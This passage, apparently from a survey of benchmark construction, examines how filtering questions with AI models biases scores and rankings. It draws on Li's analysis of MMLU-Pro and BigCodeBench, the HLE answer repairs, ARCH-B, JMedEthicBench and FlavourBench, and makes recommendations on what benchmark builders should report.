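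Two groups of experts then independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable. Models suggested further repairs, and the internal team chose the final version of each question. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain, with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Keeping them seems better than dropping them, because a specialist with access to an obscure source can still confirm a sound answer later.

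Many of the 1,143 revised questions needed changes only to the rationale, which plays no part in scoring, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues tested models separately on the text-only questions whose problem or answer they had edited. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the last column estimated from the other figures.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Edited questions, before | Edited questions, after | Unedited questions (estimate) |
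|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the edited questions. Since the other questions didn't change, the edited ones must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. That's well above the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimate, but the two numbers measure different things because some of the edits only fix notation. In computer science, formatting accounts for 94.6% of the faults in the problem statements. Faults in the answers are more serious. In every field where Zhai and colleagues made repairs, most faults in the answers are incorrect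 answers.

In the last two columns, the edited questions are easier after correction than the unedited ones for all six models, by about 19 points for Grok 4.1. The arithmetic predicts this, because a sound question had to be hard to get past the screening models, but a question with a wrong answer could pass however easy it was. Correcting the answer therefore leaves a question of ordinary difficulty.

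The gain has other possible explanations. The unedited questions include the uncertain ones, and wrong answers among those would lower the scores. Zhai and colleagues also used models to find suspicious answers and suggest repairs, which may have moved the new answers closer to those that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but some of the gain could still come from this shift.

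One published repair shows how this could happen. The question is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks what share of the draft should be accepted if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because a graphics chip runs the two steps differently, which introduces rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory and is probably what a model would answer. But if the question was about a real system, the original answer may have been right, and engineers learn this kind of detail from practice.

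The repairs do not appear to favour Alibaba's own models. Qwen3-Max gained 34.3 points on the edited questions, which is in the middle of the range. (Its original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error.) The revision also left the order of the models unchanged, so the faults in HLE seem to have distorted the scores much more than the ranking.

### Treating unanimous failure as a warning

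HLE admitted a short-answer question only if every model failed it. *ARCH-B* (September 2026) instead treats failure by every model as a sign that a question may be hard, ambiguous or invalid, and relies on people to determine which. The benchmark tests whether models can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. Its four screening models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1) all failed the same 147 candidate questions, which went to manual review along with the questions that one or two models had solved.

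Two researchers checked every question in the final set and could try to answer it before judging whether it was valid. They knew how many models had solved it but not which options the models had chosen, so a popular wrong answer couldn't sway them. They rejected questions with duplicate images, the wrong type of drawing or no clear solution, and discussed any disagreements. This left 354 questions.

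This check is easier than any that HLE's reviewers had to make, because a person can often see that two pictures are identical or that a supposed floor plan is a photograph. It also seems to have worked, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the screening, later chose the reference answer on 83.9% of the questions. A model will seldom match a wrong reference answer except by luck, so at most about a fifth of the benchmark's reference answers can be wrong, and probably far fewer. The same reasoning gives only a weak limit for the original HLE, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4%, so a much larger share of the answers could be wrong.

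Unanimous failure is a fairly weak warning on a four-option test, since four models that only guess will all miss a question about 32% of the time. Which wrong options they pick can be more informative, because four guessing models that all miss a question have only a 1 in 27 chance of picking the same wrong option. When models do agree, either the question misleads all of them or the reference answer is wrong, and reviewers should check such questions first.

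Zheng and colleagues filter their computational training questions more automatically, by the pattern of answers. They have models write five programs for each question and discard the question if all five give the same result, all fail with errors or all disagree. Otherwise the majority answer becomes the reference answer, subject to a further check by a model. This removes some unstable questions, but it can't catch an error that most of the programs share, like the software mistake that passed every gate in ToolGate. In *ARCH-B*, by contrast, an answer that all the models reject can still stand if two people look at the pictures and agree it is right.

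## MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench: what filtering by models does to rankings

LoHoSearch and the ZPD Exam each filtered their questions with only one model, so readers have to estimate how much the choice of model affected the scores. Li measured this effect on two older benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench. Public records list which of their questions each of many models got right, so Li could filter the questions with hundreds of different groups of screening models and compare the resulting scores without running any models.

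MMLU has 14,042 exam questions with four options each, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks. Each has a harder version, chosen partly by how many models in a panel solved each question. MMLU-Pro removed the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and later reviewed the rest. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 tasks, and one of its criteria is that fewer than half of a panel solved the task. None of these models had tools, so the results apply only indirectly to filters that use search or software.

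### Why a model's own vote can't raise its score

Suppose a filter runs four models, A, B, C and D, on each task and keeps the task if fewer than half of them (none or one) solve it. A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the task. The filter then keeps the task if A fails and removes it if A succeeds, because A's success brings the total to two. If none of the other three solves the task, the filter keeps it whatever A does, and if two or three solve it, the filter removes it.

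Now suppose an outside model, U, replaces A on the panel. The table shows six made-up tasks, with "+" for solved and "–" for not solved.

| Task | How many of B, C and D solve it | A | U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | + | – | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | – | + | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | + | – | no | yes |
| 5 | 2 | + | + | no | no |
| 6 | 3 | – | + | no | no |

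A and U each solve three of the six tasks. If A votes, the benchmark consists of tasks 1, 2 and 3, and A solves one of them. If U votes, it consists of tasks 1, 2 and 4, and A solves two. U also does worse with its own vote, solving none of the tasks instead of one.

This always happens. Suppose N tasks stay in whichever of the two models votes, and A solves s of them. A's vote keeps f further tasks, all of which A failed. U's vote keeps g further tasks instead, all of which A solved. Then

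s/(N + f) ≤ s/N ≤ (s + g)/(N + g).

The left side is A's score when A votes, and the right side is its score when U votes. An average can't rise when failures are added or fall when successes are added. Li proves this for any panel, threshold and set of tasks.

The proof requires that the same recorded answers are used to select the tasks and to compute the score. If A tries the tasks again, it may solve some that it failed before, and how much of the penalty remains can only be found by measuring it. The rule must also select tasks for failure, because requiring success gives the screening model an advantage, as on the ZPD Exam.

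### How large the penalty is

Li drew 100 random panels of each size and applied the published rules. For each panel member tested, Li made two versions of the panel, replacing that member with an outside model in one and replacing a different member with the same outside model in the other. The tested member voted only in the second version, so the difference between its scores on the two resulting sets of questions is the penalty for its own vote.

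In a panel of eight, a member lost 4.07 points on BigCodeBench and 6.48 on MMLU. In the largest panels, a member lost only 0.39 points on BigCodeBench (96 members) and 1.03 on MMLU (64 members).

Counting predicts most of this decline. In a panel of eight, the number of other members that solve a task ranges from zero to seven, and the remaining member's vote changes the result at only one of those eight totals. If tasks were spread evenly over the totals, one vote would decide an eighth of them. In a panel of 96 it would decide one in 96, so the penalty should be inversely proportional to panel size. This held on BigCodeBench, where penalty times panel size stayed between 32 and 38 for panels of 4 to 96 models. On MMLU the product rose from 39 to 66, so adding members reduced the penalty less.

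Many of the filters covered so far used four models or fewer. Li's figures imply a penalty of roughly 8 to 10 points for a model in a panel of four. That estimate doesn't apply directly to these benchmarks, because they have different rules and kinds of question. But it's larger than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, so ranking a screening model against models outside the panel is unreliable if its score comes from the same answers used to filter the questions.

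Running the model again removes most of the penalty. BigCodeBench presents every task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code (Complete) and a shorter natural-language instruction (Instruct). Li had panels of eight models vote with their Complete answers, then scored the same models on their Instruct answers. The models lost 1.24 points on the Instruct answers, compared with 4.05 on the Complete answers. The scores of ten models that had voted in neither panel hardly changed, so nearly all of the 1.24-point loss came from having voted. Between 31% and 34% of the penalty carried over to the new answers across panel sizes from 4 to 64, and with the two formats swapped.

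This gives a rough idea of how consistent the models are. Suppose a member's vote adds about as many tasks as it removes. In the answers used for voting, the member solved all of the removed tasks and none of the added ones, a difference of 100 percentage points. If a third of the penalty remains in the other format, the difference there is about 33 points. A failure in one format is therefore evidence that the model will fail in the other, but most of the original penalty came from luck or the wording. A second run in the same format would probably preserve more of the penalty, because the wording would be the same.

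Li calls these studies of model filters exploratory. They use one recorded run per model and format, and randomly chosen panels of models, whereas a benchmark builder might choose the strongest or cheapest models available.

### Relatives of the panel

A model that never voted can also lose points if related models voted. Li tested this on BigCodeBench with pairs of eight-model panels. In each pair, the concentrated panel had four models from one line, such as Qwen or Mistral. The spread panel kept one of those four and replaced the others with models from three other lines. Li chose replacements with similar solve rates so that neither panel would be much stronger. The panels voted with Complete answers, and Li scored Instruct answers from models that had never voted.

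Models from the dominant line scored 0.66 points lower with the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from lines whose seats hadn't changed. Li had decided in advance to call any effect under one point small, so this one counts as small. The effect was clear for six of the seven lines, ranging from 0.33 to 1.0 points. For Mistral, the estimate of 0.40 was too uncertain to count as an effect.

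For most purposes 0.66 points is negligible. However, Li scored the relatives in a different format from the one used for voting, and that change shrank the panel members' own penalty to a third of its size. Relatives scored in the voting format may lose more. The comparison is also between a line with half the votes and the same line with one vote, so it doesn't show what happens when a single line has all of them, as on the ZPD Exam.

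When Li replaced a member's relatives along with the member, the penalty grew by 0.09 to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and by 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU. Unlike the penalty for a member's own vote, this increase didn't shrink as panels got larger. A large random panel is likely to contain several models from the same line, so each vote counts for less but the line has more votes.

### The questions MMLU-Pro kept

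Li looks for the same effects in the filter used to build MMLU-Pro. The filter's eight models were four versions of Llama 2, two of Yi, and one each of Mistral and Gemma.

Under this rule, Llama 2 was the only model line whose failures alone could keep a question in. Removing a question took at least five correct answers, and only four models came from other lines. A question that all four Llama 2 models failed therefore stayed in, even if every other model answered it correctly.

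The votes aren't public, but 6,580 of the original MMLU questions can be identified in MMLU-Pro by their text. Li had separate, archived MMLU runs for five of the eight filter models. Between all questions and the kept ones, those five models' accuracy dropped 1.68 points more than that of uninvolved models with similar overall accuracy. Li calculated the same figure for all 53,130 possible groups of five in a pool of uninvolved models, and none had an extra drop that large.

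The models varied widely around that average. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each and Yi-6B gained 1.06. Llama-2-13b accounts for nearly two-thirds of the net loss, and the other four models lost about 0.8 points on average.

The result is also weaker on MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten options. Six filter models did 1.57 points worse than expected there, but 687 of 5,005 (14%) groups of models not involved in the filtering did at least as badly. The penalty on the four-option questions is hard to dismiss as chance, but it may have little effect on the MMLU-Pro scores people quote.

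Li then checked whether the filter changed which model in each pair comes out ahead, comparing their order on the kept questions with their order on the whole benchmark. Many pairs are nearly tied and switch places by chance, so Li also counted how many switch in random subsets of the same size. A reversal counts as established only if the leads in both directions are too large to be due to chance, after allowing for the number of pairs.

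| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that switch | Switches in random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 filter models and 70 not derived from them | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| MMLU, only those above 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | 0 |
| MMLU, with 79 descendants of the filter models | 11,781 | 909 | not reported | 36 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |

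Most of the 261 switches involve weak models. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The 31 models that weren't used in the filtering and scored below 40% on the full MMLU got between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, so their order on those questions is close to random. Among models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, the number of switches was normal.

In all 36 established reversals, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, the line that had four of the eight votes in the filter. Other developers made these descendants by training Llama 2 further, and the descendants were not used in the filter. Only 0.3% of the pairs reversed, but chance alone would be unlikely to put the same line behind all 36 times. A developer's fine-tuned Llama 2 model could have scored below a rival on the kept questions while scoring above it on MMLU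 as a whole.

Difficulty might explain some of this, since hard questions push weak models towards guessing, regardless of which panel chose them. Li therefore compared the kept questions with random subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct answer. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an uninvolved model, 315 switched order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. The matched subsets were still slightly easier, though. Li also can't tell which questions the models removed and which people removed in the later review, so the result doesn't prove that the votes were responsible. But the review could explain the result only if it favoured questions that are unusually hard for Llama 2, which seems a less natural explanation.

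The absence of reversals on BigCodeBench-Hard is reassuring but not strong evidence. With 148 tasks, a model that solves 30% of them has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so only a large reversal could be established. The 935 switches are also near the top of the range Li found in random subsets.

### When one model is the whole panel

Phang and colleagues' study of 18 filter models, discussed earlier, gives the best evidence about filters that rely on a single model. They trained many small classifiers on the model's internal representations of random parts of the data, rather than using its answers as votes, and removed the examples that enough of these classifiers got right. They repeated this until few examples qualified for removal. The models they tested were trained separately from the filter models, so a tested model that shared a base with the filter model was related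 to it but not identical to it, as in Li's experiment with dominant lines.

The effect on rankings was much larger than the one Li found. When the filter used the base model that a ranked model was built on, the ranked model usually fell several places among the 18. None rose, and the few that didn't fall were the weakest, which had no room to fall. Models that didn't share a base with the filter also changed order from one filter to another.

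Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for that second finding. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. With the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. When 18 models score within ten points of each other near chance, a few examples can move a model several places. On two sets of commonsense questions, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, although the exact order varied.

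This agrees with Li's results on MMLU. In both studies, much of the reordering occurs among models that score close to chance, while models related to the filter consistently fall in the rankings. A benchmark builder can reduce the random reordering by using more questions or open answers, or by filtering less strictly. None of these would stop the filter from favouring some model families over others.

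Rewriting questions until a model fails seems to have a similar effect to filtering. For the later rounds of ANLI, another set of sentence pairs, people wrote examples to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most models that Phang and colleagues tested on these examples scored at chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. They compared only a few datasets written this way and drew no firm conclusion. SealQA's writers worked against several models at once, which should spread the penalty across those models but not remove it.

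They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to use the filter model to measure how hard a dataset is. They also suggest filtering with several models. This might make the rankings more stable, but it would cost more and would still favour examples on which human annotators disagree.

### Skills that disappear from the test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, raise a more basic objection to filtering by failure. A filter can remove all examples of a skill that the task requires but the filter model has already mastered. For instance, if every model on a panel can read dates correctly, the filter will remove questions that mainly test dates. A later model could then often misread dates without losing points on the benchmark, even though its users would soon notice the errors.

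They also argue that filtering can raise a model's score relative to others because its errors differ from the filter model's, even if it is no better overall. For example, suppose a filter model solves 70 of 100 questions, and the builders keep the 30 it fails. Model G also solves 70 of the 100, but its errors are unrelated to the filter model's, so it solves 21 of the 30. Model H solves everything the filter model does and five more questions. H solves 75 of the original 100 questions to G's 70, but it scores 17% on the benchmark, while G scores 70%.

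Bowman and Dahl worry that developers could exploit this, for example by avoiding the filter model's training data so that their own model makes different mistakes. That would be a strange way to develop a commercial model, but the ranking can be wrong even if nobody tries to exploit the filter, because a model built on an existing one usually shares some of its errors. The Llama 2 descendants are probably an example.

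The objection is weaker when a benchmark's builder only wants to know what current models can't do. The filter is then meant to leave out mastered skills, and their absence matters only if someone reads the score as a measure of ability in the whole field. Filtering also lets a benchmark separate good models with fewer questions. Bowman and Dahl themselves point out that distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as much data as distinguishing 80% from 81%. A benchmark full of questions that every model solves therefore has to be very large, and running it on agents that make dozens of tool calls per question could cost more than most research groups can afford.

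Bowman and Dahl would rather keep a conventional benchmark with harder and better-checked examples, and add occasional contests in which people look for each system's failures. An easier compromise would be to release a random sample of the unfiltered candidates alongside the hard set. Developers could then see whether a gain on the hard questions comes with a loss on the ordinary ones.

### Checking a finished benchmark

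Some benchmark builders have tested their own filters for bias. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Its builders gave 3,350 requests to five models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Refusing is the correct response, so the filter kept requests that some of these models had handled correctly, and any bias should favour those five families.

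Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from these families with three from families that had no part in the filter. The 15 averaged about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point safety scale. The difference was not significant in a test that treated each model as one observation (p = 0.30), but their 95% interval for it runs from 0.03 to 2.11, which just excludes zero. With only three models in one group, the comparison is weak evidence for or against a difference.

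The breakdown by family is more informative. Claude and GPT models averaged 8.8, compared with 6.2 for the outside models. Qwen models scored 6.3, and Gemini and DeepSeek models scored about 5.6. If taking part in the filter gave every family a large advantage, Gemini and DeepSeek would have to be much less safe than their scores suggest. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores of Claude and GPT to their safety training, which is plausible, but they concede that they can't rule out a smaller effect from taking part in the filter.

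They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, which was used in the filter, scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.1 may be the safer model.

The filter was also mild. It kept 58% of the requests, and Liu and colleagues then used other models to turn them into longer conversations before testing any models. A filter that keeps 5% of its candidates and uses them unchanged could easily have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues already have the five models' responses, so they could test their filter more directly by rerunning it with one model family left out at a time and checking whether that family's lead changes.

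*FlavourBench* (2026), a benchmark of cooking tasks, checks how much its rankings depend on one of the models used to filter tasks, though it filters for validity rather than difficulty. Repeating the selection without Claude Fable 5, the model that most restricted the choice of tasks, kept 71.0% of the original tasks. The scores of the other 26 systems changed by 0.65 points on average and by at most 1.37. The top system stayed first, and 92.9% of pairs of systems kept their order.

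This is good evidence that no single model determined the ranking on FlavourBench. The result may not hold for difficulty filters, where a model's vote depends directly on whether it can solve the task. Builders can still apply the same method to those filters, with almost no extra work once they have saved the votes.

### What shared tools could add

MMLU-Pro, BigCodeBench-Hard, Phang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all used models without tools, so here we can only infer the effect of giving every model on a panel the same search service or database.

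The inequality for a model's own vote doesn't depend on how the model found its answer. If a builder discards questions that agents solve with search, an agent's vote still can't raise its own recorded score with search. But the size of the penalty and the group of models that share it could differ.

Related models lose points together because they tend to fail the same questions. A shared tool can have the same effect on otherwise unrelated models. For example, if eight models from eight developers use the same search index, they will probably all fail the questions that depend on pages missing from it.

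Suppose each of three search services lacks the necessary page for 20% of questions, and the missing pages are independent across services. An agent solves 60% of the questions whose page it can reach, so it solves 48% of the unfiltered pool with any of the services. The builders keep the questions that fewer than half of a panel of agents solve. The table shows what a new agent of the same ability would score on those questions, assuming that all the agents succeed independently of one another when the page is available.

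| Panel | New agent on service 1 | New agent on service 2 | New agent on service 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 models, all on service 1 | 25% | 48% | 48% |
| 96 models, all on service 1 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 8 models, half on service 1 and half on service 2 | 35% | 35% | 48% |

When eight models use service 1, the builders keep all the questions whose page that service lacks, but only about 17% of the others. The missing pages therefore affect 59% of the benchmark instead of 20%. A new agent that uses service 1 can't solve those questions, even if its developer has no connection to the panel.

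Adding models to the panel makes this worse. A panel of 96 models rarely fails a reachable question by bad luck, so almost every question it keeps is unreachable. By contrast, Li found that a model's own vote matters less in a larger panel. Dividing the panel between two services treats both equally, but agents on a third service still have an advantage.

Requiring at least one panel member to succeed reverses the bias, as it does for models. A new agent on service 1 then scores 60%, and the others still score 48%.

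Real differences would probably be smaller. Search services have many of the same gaps, and shared gaps give no service an advantage. An agent can also often find the same fact on another page. Questions vary in difficulty too, so a large panel would still keep some reachable questions that most agents can't solve.

Tools could even reduce the bias that comes from model lines. Two related models may lack the same fact because they learned from similar data, and a search can supply that fact to both. Their remaining failures might then depend more on how they plan and read, which they may or may not have in common. It's hard to predict whether shared tools would increase the total bias or mostly move it from model lines to groups of models that use the same tools.

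An experiment could separate the two effects. A researcher would start with questions that no model has filtered and a fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus. BrowseComp-Plus's own questions wouldn't work because they had already passed BrowseComp's filter. The researcher would make two copies of the collection and delete a different random fifth of the supporting documents from each. Both copies would be about equally good, and the researcher would know which questions each one makes harder.

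Four model lines with six models each would be enough for a first test. Four models from each line would vote, and the other two would only be scored. With 500 questions and one attempt on each of the two copies of the collection, this takes 24,000 runs. The researcher could then form many four-model panels from the recorded results, with members from one line or all four, and one copy of the collection or both. As in Li's study, the panels would need similar average solve rates.

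After filtering the questions with a panel from one model line that uses one copy of the tool, the researcher would calculate how far each agent's score drops from its score on the unfiltered questions. The drop among agents that share neither the line nor the copy shows how much harder the questions have become for everyone. Any further drop among agents from other lines that use the same copy is the effect of the tool, and any further drop among agents from the same line that use the other copy is the effect of the line. If the further drop among agents that share both is larger than the two effects added together, shared tools make the bias towards a model line worse.

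The same design would work for scientific software. The researcher could disable different functions in two copies of a program, or put different errors in two copies of a database. With a database, the reference answers would have to come from an independent source, or the errors would carry over into the answers, as they did in DRBENCHER.

### What builders should report

Li recommends that builders who filter with models publish the panel's members and the model line each belongs to, the exact rule, and the result of every vote. The rule should say what happens in a tie. If four of eight models solve a question, MMLU-Pro's rule keeps it because only questions solved by more than half the models are removed, while BigCodeBench-Hard's rule would remove it because only questions solved by fewer than half are kept.

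Anyone who publishes rankings on such a benchmark should list separately the models that helped filter the questions, along with their relatives, and state whether their scores come from the same answers used for filtering. If they do, and the rule keeps questions that models failed, taking part can't have raised a model's score. If the model answered the questions again, the direction of the effect isn't certain, and someone has to measure it.

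When the models on a panel have tools, the record of each vote also needs to include the details recommended earlier for difficulty labels, including which search service the model used. Otherwise readers can't tell whether two unrelated models failed a question because it is hard or because they searched the same incomplete index.

The recorded votes are probably the most useful item on the list, because they let other researchers repeat the filter while leaving out a particular model, model line or tool.

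Li also discusses ways to reduce the bias itself, but none removes it completely. Adding models to a panel reduces the influence of each member's own vote, but not the influence of its relatives. Choosing the panel from more model lines reduces the disadvantage of a dominant line, although Li didn't test whether this makes the ranking more accurate. Another method is to choose questions with the models of half the developers and score only the models of the other half. No model is then scored on questions it helped to choose, but related models could still be in different halves, for example if Meta is in one and a company that has fine-tuned Llama 2 is in the other.
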